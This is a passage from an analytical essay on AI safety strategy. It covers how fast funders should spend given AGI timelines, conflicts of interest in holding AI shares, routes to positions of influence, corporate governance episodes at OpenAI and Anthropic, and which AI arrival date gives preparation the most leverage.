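Their model started with about $4 billion, which they assumed would grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. Doubling yearly spending made the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and the stock of influence 1.15 times as fast. Research lost about 3% of its value each year and influence about 25%, so after five years 86% of the research would remain but only 29% of the influence. Influence also became more expensive as others competed for it. They estimated that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. This competition is a reason to buy influence early, but influence loses value so quickly that there is also a reason to wait until it will matter.

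The best spending rate came out at 5% to 35% of capital a year, while funders were actually spending at most 3%. The highest rate, about 35%, applied if safety was hard and the median date for AGI was 2030. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the best rate was about 12%. For medium difficulty, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% with a 2030 median and 15% with a 2040 median, compared with spending a constant 4% a year. These are proportional gains, so a 20% chance of success would rise to about 28% with the 2030 median.

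Because the curve is S-shaped, the advice also depends on how rich the funder is. A funder with ten times as much money should spend much faster, because it can soon reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one may do better to save until it can reach that part. In the model, ten times the funding roughly doubled the discounted chance of success, from 32% to 67%, and a tenth of the funding cut it to 9%.

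These results are now mainly of historical interest. Tristan Cook supplied the inputs and admitted that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model assumes that outsiders' research makes no difference and that funders cannot delay AGI. It also treats all donors as a single donor, although a small donor has to allow for how others will respond to her gifts. When the model appeared in October 2022, Metaculus's median date for AGI was 2040. In July 2026, its median for a first general AI system was 2032, so the 2030 case, with rates of 25% to 35%, now looks closer to the middle of the range than to one end.

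Savings can be lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate of $32.3 billion in wealth available to effective altruists included $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published their model, wiping out more than half of the estimated wealth.

Michael Dickens found much lower rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research will make it safe. If they have funded too little research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If the median date for AGI is ten years away, they should spend 5% of their capital a year in the first decade. If the median is about 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. If it is a century away, they should spend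 nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Both models imply faster spending when AGI is near, but 5% a year is very different from 35%. Much of the difference probably comes from how they value money left over after AGI. In Dickens's model, survivors benefit from whatever capital they have left, while in Cook and Corlouer's, leftover money has no value. It also had no value in an earlier version of Dickens's model, and donors spent far more each decade, in some conditions everything they had. So the dispute between Rudolf and his critic over what money can achieve after AGI also affects how quickly to spend beforehand.

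Planning for medium AI timelines when short ones are right does more harm than the reverse mistake. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) modelled a funder who goes from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones. Changing the spending plan to match raises the model's measure of success by 40%, compared with only 20% when the funder's view shifts the other way. On these figures, a funder who cannot tell which timelines are right should spend somewhat faster than a plan midway between the two.

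### How quickly the field can use money

These models let donors buy more research whenever they like, though at a falling rate of return. In reality, donors can't hire more experienced safety researchers than there are. Cook and Corlouer observed that funders were short of both staff to assess proposals and large projects that could use money well. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion decides to spend 25% in its first year. If its average grant is $500,000, it has to make 5,000 grants, and if each staff member can assess 50 a year, it needs 100 of them. If it hires them in 2030, they may take until 2032 to learn the job.

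Early money can remove this limit by training researchers and people who can judge their work. In discussing his model, Dickens treated people's time like money and counted recruiting and training as investment. If this made the workforce grow by 20% a year and the median date for AGI was 2050, the best plan in the model was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. That plan would be disastrous if AGI came in 2032, and it leaves no one doing the research that recruits learn from. But a field growing at 20% a year is about two and a half times as large after five years, so funding a training programme in 2027 may do more to prepare for 2032 than keeping the same money in shares.

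Large new sources of money are another reason for small donors to give early. According to Cook and Corlouer, Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave $243.5 million to reduce risks from AI between 2015 and 2022. In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit foundation received a stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion for the stake alone, and promised an initial $25 billion for health and for making society resilient to AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that staff had pledged shares worth billions.

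Much of the promised money may go to medicine or poverty rather than AI safety, and founders and staff cannot easily sell shares in a private company. But if total yearly spending on AI safety rose tenfold by 2031 and η was 1, each further dollar would do a tenth as much good. q would then be 0.1, and the 1.61-fold growth in the earlier example would fall far short of offsetting that. A donor who has cash now can fund work in the years before the pledged shares are sold. If the field grew enough to use ten times as much money equally well, q would not fall, which is another reason to fund training early.

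Large donors may also leave some work unfunded. A foundation whose wealth consists of OpenAI shares might hesitate to pay for a campaign to restrict OpenAI. Money from people with no stake in AI companies could remain scarce for such work even if the field as a whole became rich, so a small donor could reasonably save some of her money for it.

### Holding AI shares for altruistic ends

An altruist who does save has a reason to hold AI shares that an ordinary investor lacks. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably do well just when money for safety is most urgent. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar does four units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case. An index fund grows 1.3-fold either way. AI shares grow 2.2-fold if progress is fast and fall to 0.4 of their price if it is slow, so their average return is the same. The expected good from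 each dollar is

index fund: (1.3 × 4 + 1.3 × 1) / 2 = 3.25

AI shares: (2.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) / 2 = 4.6.

These figures are invented, and the advantage disappears if fast progress leaves the altruist no time to sell her shares and use the money. Fast progress could also bring in so many other donors that each dollar she gave would do less good than in the slow case.

Holding the shares also creates a conflict of interest. If a donor with most of her wealth in Nvidia funds a campaign to limit the supply of AI chips, its success could cost her far more than the grant. She may sincerely want the limit and still find reasons to fund something else. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity face the same conflict, since a pause they think would make the world safer could shrink their planned gifts. Their bias is harder to notice than ordinary greed because they can tell themselves that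 a higher share price helps their cause.

Buying shares may also help the companies a donor wants to restrain. If she buys them from another investor, the company receives nothing directly, but a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Money she spends on newly issued shares in a private AI company can pay for its chips. A small holding also wouldn't give her a say in what the company does. Cook and Corlouer guessed that investing in AI companies to influence their decisions might cost about $100 million a year, a thousand times the cost of one person working to build the field.

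A donor can reduce the conflict by setting her sale dates in advance and letting someone who owns no AI shares choose the grants. Employees of private companies have less choice about when to sell, because they may have to wait for a stock-market listing or for the company's permission.

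## The argument for holding positions of influence beforehand

A few executives and directors decide whether an AI company trains its next model. A donor can pay for research and lobbying, but she has no vote in that decision. Ministers, judges and members of standards committees will make other decisions that matter as much. Hardly anyone reaches such a position quickly, so some people conclude that they should start working towards one now.

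*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI compresses decades of change into a few years, the people already in office will make most of the important decisions. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for years, and replacing them can take months or years. A crisis that lasts eight months will therefore begin and end with nearly the same people in charge. They will rely mostly on what they knew at the start, and AI advisers will help only those who have learned to use and trust them.

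Influence from outside may shrink at the same time. A machine-learning researcher can now refuse to work for a company she considers reckless, and the company will struggle to replace her. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a "union of concerned computer scientists", whose members would refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain red lines. Once AI does the research, a strike would do the company almost no harm. Other workers would lose leverage in the same way as the value of their labour fell.

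MacAskill gives a further reason to care who decides in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He treats the value of the future as a product of how well people handle several separate challenges, so that one bad failure spoils the rest. With five challenges and a 50% chance of success at each, independent decisions give a

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

chance of getting everything right. A single leader with a 40% chance of being wise about everything would do far better on average. But this is a poor reason to seek power oneself, because nearly every would-be ruler has believed that he was one of the wise ones.

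### How long it takes to reach a position

The table gives rough lead times for an American graduate who starts in January 2027 with no experience in AI or politics, and for institutions whose planning begins that same month.

| Position or institution | Usual time needed | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Aide to a member of Congress | Under a year | 2027 |
| Engineer on an AI safety team, after retraining | 1–2 years | 2028 |
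| Member of the House of Representatives | Until the next election | January 2029 |
| New national regulator | 3–5 years | 2030 |
| New international institution | 4–9 years | 2031 |
| Researcher with a doctorate | 5–6 years | 2032 |
| Senior government official | 10–15 years | 2037 |
| Chair of a congressional committee | 10 years or more after election | 2039 |
| Federal judge | 15 years or more | 2042 |

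If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, only the aide will be in position by then. In Todd's fast scenario, the engineer would also be in position in time, and perhaps the new member of Congress, who would be one of 435 House members. The researcher would finish her doctorate at about Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, October 2032. The committee chair and the judge would reach their positions in time only under forecasts like Erdil's 2045.

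The quickest way to gain influence is usually to work for someone who already holds office. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the two years of the Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 may be the most important ever for AI. Its members need staff now, and a senator who won that election will serve until January 2033. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A standalone AI bill would need 60 votes to pass and 67 to override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Anyone who wants such a law before 2029 therefore has to persuade people who are already in office. Even without a new law, members can question company staff under oath and hold up nominees for posts that affect AI.

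Institutions also take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it was established in 1957. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. As MacAskill recounts in his essay for Forethought, they started negotiating definitive ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Experts can join a standards committee within months, but the committee typically needs about three years to agree on an international standard.

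Preparation can greatly shorten these times. Anthropic announced that it had given METR's staff employee-like access only 33 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such arrangements. It could move that fast because METR already existed and had spent a year reviewing the company's risk reports. Wiblin wants people to draft good AI laws while they still have time to think, because he expects the willingness to act on AI to become 10 or 100 times greater after the next shocking incident. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act included many powers that the Justice Department had sought for years. Having a text ready does not guarantee a good law, however, and civil libertarians have criticised the act ever since.

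### Personal power and shared capacity

Some preparation gives power to one person, and some of it builds laws, audits or agreements that bind whoever is in charge. Take a Maravian official who thinks her country will face a crucial decision about AI at some point between 2028 and 2040. If she becomes head of the AI regulator and keeps the post for four of those twelve years, she has a one in three chance of being there when the decision comes. Alternatively, she could persuade parliament to require an outside audit before any company trains a larger model. With a 5% chance of repeal each year, that law has a

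0.95^12 ≈ 54%

chance of surviving the whole period, and it applies whoever runs the regulator.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is an attempt to build something of this kind. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is checking a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

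A separate METR review shows why outside access is useful. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public report understated how much development was accelerating. An employee might have reached the same conclusions, but could not have published them as freely.

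The arrangement's weakness is that Anthropic controls it. The company chooses its evaluators and can black out evidence, as it did in METR's report on acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended those redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

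In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would remove some of this discretion. According to the summary of his principles in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new round of training and admit embedded evaluators, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Legislation could also protect companies that want to slow down together. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to avoid breaking competition law when they make safety agreements.

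### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned as the company's president. OpenAI's founders had given the board this authority so that it could put the interests of humanity ahead of profit.

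The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Many of them stood to lose money because a planned sale of employee shares was at risk. Altman came back, and three of the four directors left the board.

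The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff and computers. They had given employees almost no evidence against him and had no successor the staff would accept. A better-prepared board might have won, so the episode does not prove board seats are useless. But someone who spends ten years getting one also needs allies among the employees and investors before using it. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. He and Brockman were still leading OpenAI on 30 November 2026 when, according to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

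### Anthropic at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they believed a safety-minded company at the frontier could influence how others built AI. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

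Competition has also influenced Anthropic. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for the change, because a lone pause might leave the frontier to less careful companies. But the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

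In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Meanwhile, METR was measuring the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic itself.

Anthropic took further steps on its own in November. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. For two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make later models more capable. It plans to publish a policy framework on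 the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

These steps are small compared with the acceleration. Even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, a year at the new pace would still contain

1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7

years of progress at the old one, and smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Nor can outsiders confirm it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before it listed its shares on 19 November. On the other side, Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, it has sometimes paid a substantial price for caution.

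In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

Running a frontier AI company gave Amodei an audience and allowed him to let evaluators in without waiting for a law, but it did not free the company from competition. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise when rivals were close, which is a reason to value its proposals for binding laws more than its new voluntary commitments.

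### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later had 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

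Amodei's first essay came about six weeks later, followed by a voluntary White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors. Trump, who had opposed the call for a slowdown, created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, a former US attorney. But its task is to plan responses to threats from AI, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

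It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to any of this, because AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face earlier in July. Wiblin thinks that attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. If he is right, Coxon's resignation had more effect than the letter's thousand signatures. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, but the people who signed the 2026 letter made no threats. Insiders have the most influence when they are willing to leave and their companies still depend on them.

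### Distrust, racing and capture

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase their power, such as raising money, seeking influence in governments and giving jobs to people who share their concerns. He does not accuse them of selfishness, but outsiders cannot easily tell good motives from bad ones when both lead to the same behaviour, so they judge the community's actions by their effect on the balance of power and resist them. As examples of this resistance, he cites public criticism of billionaire donors, journalists who portrayed AI safety as a conspiracy, and the rise of a movement for fast, open-source development. He expects struggles for power over AI to get harder as people who are extremely good at winning such struggles realise how valuable control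 over AI is.

Ngo accepts that nobody can get anything done without some power. He recommends work that others will see as legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing any group from gaining too much control. He also thinks that as the dangers of AI become obvious, it will matter less whether officials were already worried about it and more whether they can respond sensibly under stress. A later reviewer of Ngo's post argued that the American electoral system would make AI a partisan issue no matter how cooperatively safety advocates behaved. Voters have not divided that way so far. Wiblin reports that almost 80% of Republicans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, about the same share as among Americans overall.

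A person who joins an AI company to make it safer may also help it move faster. thezvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence has encouraged its rivals both to race and to copy its safety practices. The harm depends on how fast those rivals would have moved anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the commercial race in November 2022, four months before Anthropic released a chatbot. But by late 2026 the clearest evidence of acceleration came from inside Anthropic, which makes it hard to argue that the company merely keeps up with others. An employee who tests models for dangerous behaviour speeds up the race less than one who makes training more efficient, although safer products also sell better.

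A position may also change the person who holds it. If she has a 5% chance each year of coming to put the institution's interests ahead of her original aims, she has a 40% chance of doing so within ten years. The longest routes to influence carry the most risk of this. Ngo, who has since left OpenAI, now thinks the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI companies came to capture so much of "AI safety". Money adds to the risk, especially for staff who own shares in a newly listed company.

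An official may drop a proposal because she has learned why it would fail, not because she has been corrupted. Before taking the job, she can write down what would make her resign and give the list to a friend outside the institution, which would make it easier to tell learning from corruption.

### When everyone reasons this way

Nothing in the argument depends on having good values. A nationalist party, a religious movement or a company that wants no regulation could also conclude that it should place its members in key positions before the transition. In a standard economic model of such contests, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With n equally strong groups that all value the prize equally, their combined spending is

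(n − 1) / n

of what the prize is worth, which is half of it for two groups and 90% for ten. Each group still has the same chance as if nobody had spent anything.

Countries face the same problem. According to Observer, China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up. Amodei has also proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which makes that suspicion easier to understand.

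One reply is that staying out leaves influence to people with fewer scruples. This is sometimes true, but every group can say it about the others. MacAskill gives several reasons to prefer cooperation. People who pursue aims that others share meet less resistance. Someone who didn't know which group she would belong to would want to increase what everyone could have, not one group's share. And anyone planning to use power well should doubt that she will, and doubt that she can recognise who else would. He adds that these arguments are not decisive, since the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage spent decades building influence. However, those movements argued in public for rights they wanted many others to have.

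### Who chose them

The people who will live with the results of the transition did not choose the people preparing to steer it. Even a wise and well-meaning group would deny others a say in their future. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that if the problem is concentrated power, the answer is a broad coalition that can slow or stop AI companies, and that placing a few "value-aligned" people in important jobs is far too narrow a strategy.

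The heads of AI companies are already largely self-chosen, so avoiding positions of influence would not give the public control over the decisions. How someone gains a position, and whether others can remove her, matters more. A candidate who tells voters what she intends to do about AI, and can lose her seat for it, does not bypass the public, but someone who joins a ministry to work secretly for a private plan does, even if the plan is good. MacAskill's calculation in favour of a single wise leader does not address this objection, because it leaves out whether anyone agreed to be led, and he himself prefers systems that distribute power.

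The public and many insiders already hold similar views on the pace of AI. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think too slowly. Voters have had much less chance to consider who should own other star systems or what rights digital minds should have. MacAskill suggests that laws on such questions expire unless a later legislature renews them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. A 19-year law passed in 2030 would come up for renewal in 2049, when voters would know much more about what AI had done.

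## Which arrival date gives early effort the most effect

Someone who expects AI to take over AI research around 2035 may still do more good by preparing for 2027. Few people would be ready for the earlier date, so their work would be a larger share of the total preparation. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney separates how likely each date is from how much impact people can have if it comes, and points out that likelihood has received far more attention.

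Leverage is the expected effect of a given effort if the transition comes at a particular date, leaving aside how likely that date is. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare leverage if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They call the paper a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

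In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first. Governments and most industries have barely adapted to AI, and better software drives progress so fast that one company or country may gain a decisive lead. In the 2035 scenario, people have had about a decade to get used to AI, but other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may be ahead. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the earlier scenarios.

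### Risk reduction and the value of what it saves

A person can affect the long-term future by making AI takeover less likely, in which case

effect = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover.

Or she can improve a future in which humans stay in control, for example by preventing a coup, in which case

effect = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover.

The value of work to prevent takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. People who favour early dates usually argue that they can reduce the risk more if AI comes soon, which addresses only the first factor. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by three percentage points if AI arrives in 2027, or by two if it arrives in 2035. If a future without takeover is worth 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, her work is worth 0.006 with the 2027 arrival and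 0.008 with the 2035 one, so it has more effect if AI arrives later.

The EA Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, assigns a value of 0 to a future after AI takeover and 1 to the best achievable future. It also assumes that nobody can affect how good the future would be after a takeover.

### Neglect, access and time to grow

In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether he should favour plans for early AI arrival more than its probability alone would justify. One consideration in the answers was neglect, which favours early dates and perhaps very late ones too, since people may lose interest in AI safety if progress stalls. Another was access, because some people who worried about AI already worked at the companies likely to build it soon, whereas a government or a less sympathetic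 company might build it later. The possibility of war or some other catastrophe also favours early dates, because it could ruin any long plan.

The argument about access has held up only partly. Anthropic did not exist when Kokotajlo asked his question, yet the main evidence for automation in 2027 now comes from its models. Its founders came from OpenAI and shared many of the same worries, so people concerned about safety kept their access even though the leading companies changed. They may not be as lucky if the US or Chinese government takes over. The argument from neglect is also weaker than it was in 2020, now that more than a thousand AI company staff have publicly asked for ways to slow down.

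Later dates leave more time to gather money, people and knowledge. MacAskill and Taylor say effective altruism has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Over the eight years between 2027 and 2035, growth at those rates multiplies resources by

1.10^8 ≈ 2.1 to 1.25^8 ≈ 6.0.

By 2045 the multiple would be between 6 and 56. Such growth can reverse suddenly, and the EA Forum version had to subtract $16.5 billion of FTX money to estimate how fast funds had grown in the past.

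When AGI seemed decades away, growing the movement looked much better than direct research. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Toby Ord wrote that we are "nearsighted with respect to time". A researcher who starts too early may study the wrong danger, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done early might easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while recruiting people or correcting the field's direction early might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.

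That hundredfold gain takes about 25 years at 20% annual growth. Ord could expect to have that long when he wrote the essay, because the median forecast in a 2014 survey of experts was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If the transition comes in 2032, five years of growth would turn one hour into only two and a half. Researchers can also foresee a problem more clearly when it is five years away. Ord's reasoning therefore supports more direct research now than it did then.

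He gave one reason to start some research early even when the danger is far off. A project may have stages that must be done in order, as builders must finish each storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people later cannot fully make up for a late start. He was least certain of this point, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

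### An early model of leverage

Ord later added another reason for early research, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If a danger comes soon, less work will have gone into preventing it, so each extra unit of work does more. Cotton-Barratt built a model around this idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so an extra day's work is worth half as much if the total is twice as large.

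He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The relative value of working on the early case was

ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total work.

Relevance measures how useful today's work is, given how poorly we can foresee the problem. The last ratio is the total work people will do if AI comes late, divided by the total if it comes early. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave

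0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Direct work on the early case was therefore about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that case less than a quarter as likely as the later one. In a second model, where work done now keeps attracting further work, work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. The inputs varied so much that multiplying all the lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.12, and all the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be doing too little for the early one.

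His early period ran until 2035, so it includes two of Forethought's three dates, 2027 and 2035. But his reasoning can also distinguish between those two. Suppose the total work on AI safety grows by 20% a year. By 2035 it will be 4.3 times as large as in 2027, so a researcher who contributes the same amount either way reduces the risk 4.3 times as much if the date is 2027. A donor whose fund also grows by 20% a year has the same effect with either date, because she can give 4.3 times as much in 2035. If her fund grows by only 10% a year, she reduces the risk about twice as much if the date is 2027, provided she can find useful work to pay for in time.

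### How good a future without takeover would be

MacAskill and Taylor estimate the value of a future without AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of four conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold. First, no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Second, no other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, ruins the future. Third, enough of the people with power start with values that would become good after careful thought. Fourth, those people do that thinking well and find ways to trade with people who want other things. MacAskill and Taylor treat a future that meets all four conditions as close to the best possible, and assume that failing any one of them makes a near-best future very unlikely.

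| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
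| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note contains an arithmetical error. Taylor's factors for 2045 give

0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.157,

but the note prints 0.14. Her 2035 future is therefore worth about 1.75 times her 2045 future, not 1.93 times. MacAskill's 2045 product is also slightly lower than the printed 0.043, which raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62.

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 future highest. It is worth 1.31 times as much as the 2027 future on Taylor's figures and 1.56 times as much on MacAskill's (1.54 in the note, which uses rounded products). Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would have more leverage in 2027 only if she could then cut it by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.6 on MacAskill's.

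The 2027 future scores lower mainly because very fast progress makes a coup easier and leaves people less time to decide which values to give AI. By 2035, institutions have had longer to prepare, and progress is probably slower. Waiting until 2045 adds years in which a war or pandemic could happen before superintelligence can help prevent it. It also makes China more likely to lead, which both authors consider much worse for the future.

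### How much depends on China

MacAskill gives a 60% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage in the 2045 scenario, and thinks China and the United States equally likely to be that country. He puts the chance of extreme power concentration at 50% if it is China. Chinese dominance therefore contributes

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 15%

to the risk, out of a total of about 20%. In 2027, when he gives China only a 5% chance of winning the race, it contributes about 2%. He also expects a Chinese victory to make it much less likely that people with good enough values hold power. If his 2045 figures for power concentration and values were the same as his 2035 figures, the 2045 future would be worth 0.065, almost as much as the 0.068 he gives 2035.

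The comparison also depends on what happens to the United States. MacAskill puts the risk of extreme power concentration there at 10% to 20%, depending on the date. But Ord says in an interview (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*) that it is very hard to know what state America will be in by the later 2030s, or whether it will still be an ally of Europe. Nobody can say who will govern China in 2045, either. Someone who expects the two countries' systems to become more alike should see much less difference between MacAskill's later dates.

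Taylor's ranking depends more on her doubts about how well people will reflect than on China. She worries that persuasive AI and harmful ideologies will corrupt people's values more if the transition comes late. If she gave 2045 the same 55% chance of good reflection as 2035, its value would rise from 0.157 to 0.216, slightly above her figure for 2027. Taylor and MacAskill agree on the best date partly for different reasons, and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments, so their agreement adds little independent support.

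Small changes to the estimates could also remove 2035's advantage over 2027. Raising Taylor's 2027 figures from 76% to 83%, from 57% to 62% and from 50% to 55% would make the two futures equally valuable. She calls most of her numbers "illegible guesses", and both authors say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. When they began, they expected the later dates to do best. Their argument that leverage depends on the value of the future is much stronger than their case for any particular year.

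### Researchers, donors and people who want a better future

Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to focus on early arrival dates. Such people are scarce, and a funder cannot quickly train more. If Cotton-Barratt's reasoning is right, their advantage in 2027 could be several times larger than the 30% to 60% by which the 2035 future is more valuable. But when the note appeared, they had nearly two years until the end of 2027, and by the end of 2026 they would have only about half that. Someone who needs six months to become useful would have had about 17 useful months if she had started when the note appeared, but only about six if she started at the end of 2026.

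For funders trying to prevent a takeover, the note recommends arrival dates closer to 2035, because they would struggle to find useful ways to spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. Slower progress at a later date might also give them a long period to pay for human-level AI researchers that people can still control. A funder could then hire a million copies of a good researcher without finding and interviewing a million people.

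A small donor hardly faces the problem of spending money fast enough. With $100,000, she can pay one researcher's salary for a year without needing a new institution to spend the money. Her fund may also grow more slowly than the field's total funding, especially if employees of AI companies begin giving away their shares. The advice to plan for 2035 therefore suits a foundation with billions of dollars better than it suits her.

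According to the note, people trying to improve a future without takeover should tentatively focus on dates more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. MacAskill and Taylor do not estimate how much more likely. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.29 times as much at the later date. But if someone had less access to decision-makers in 2045 and could achieve only three quarters as much, the advantage would disappear. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether better understanding would make up for such losses.

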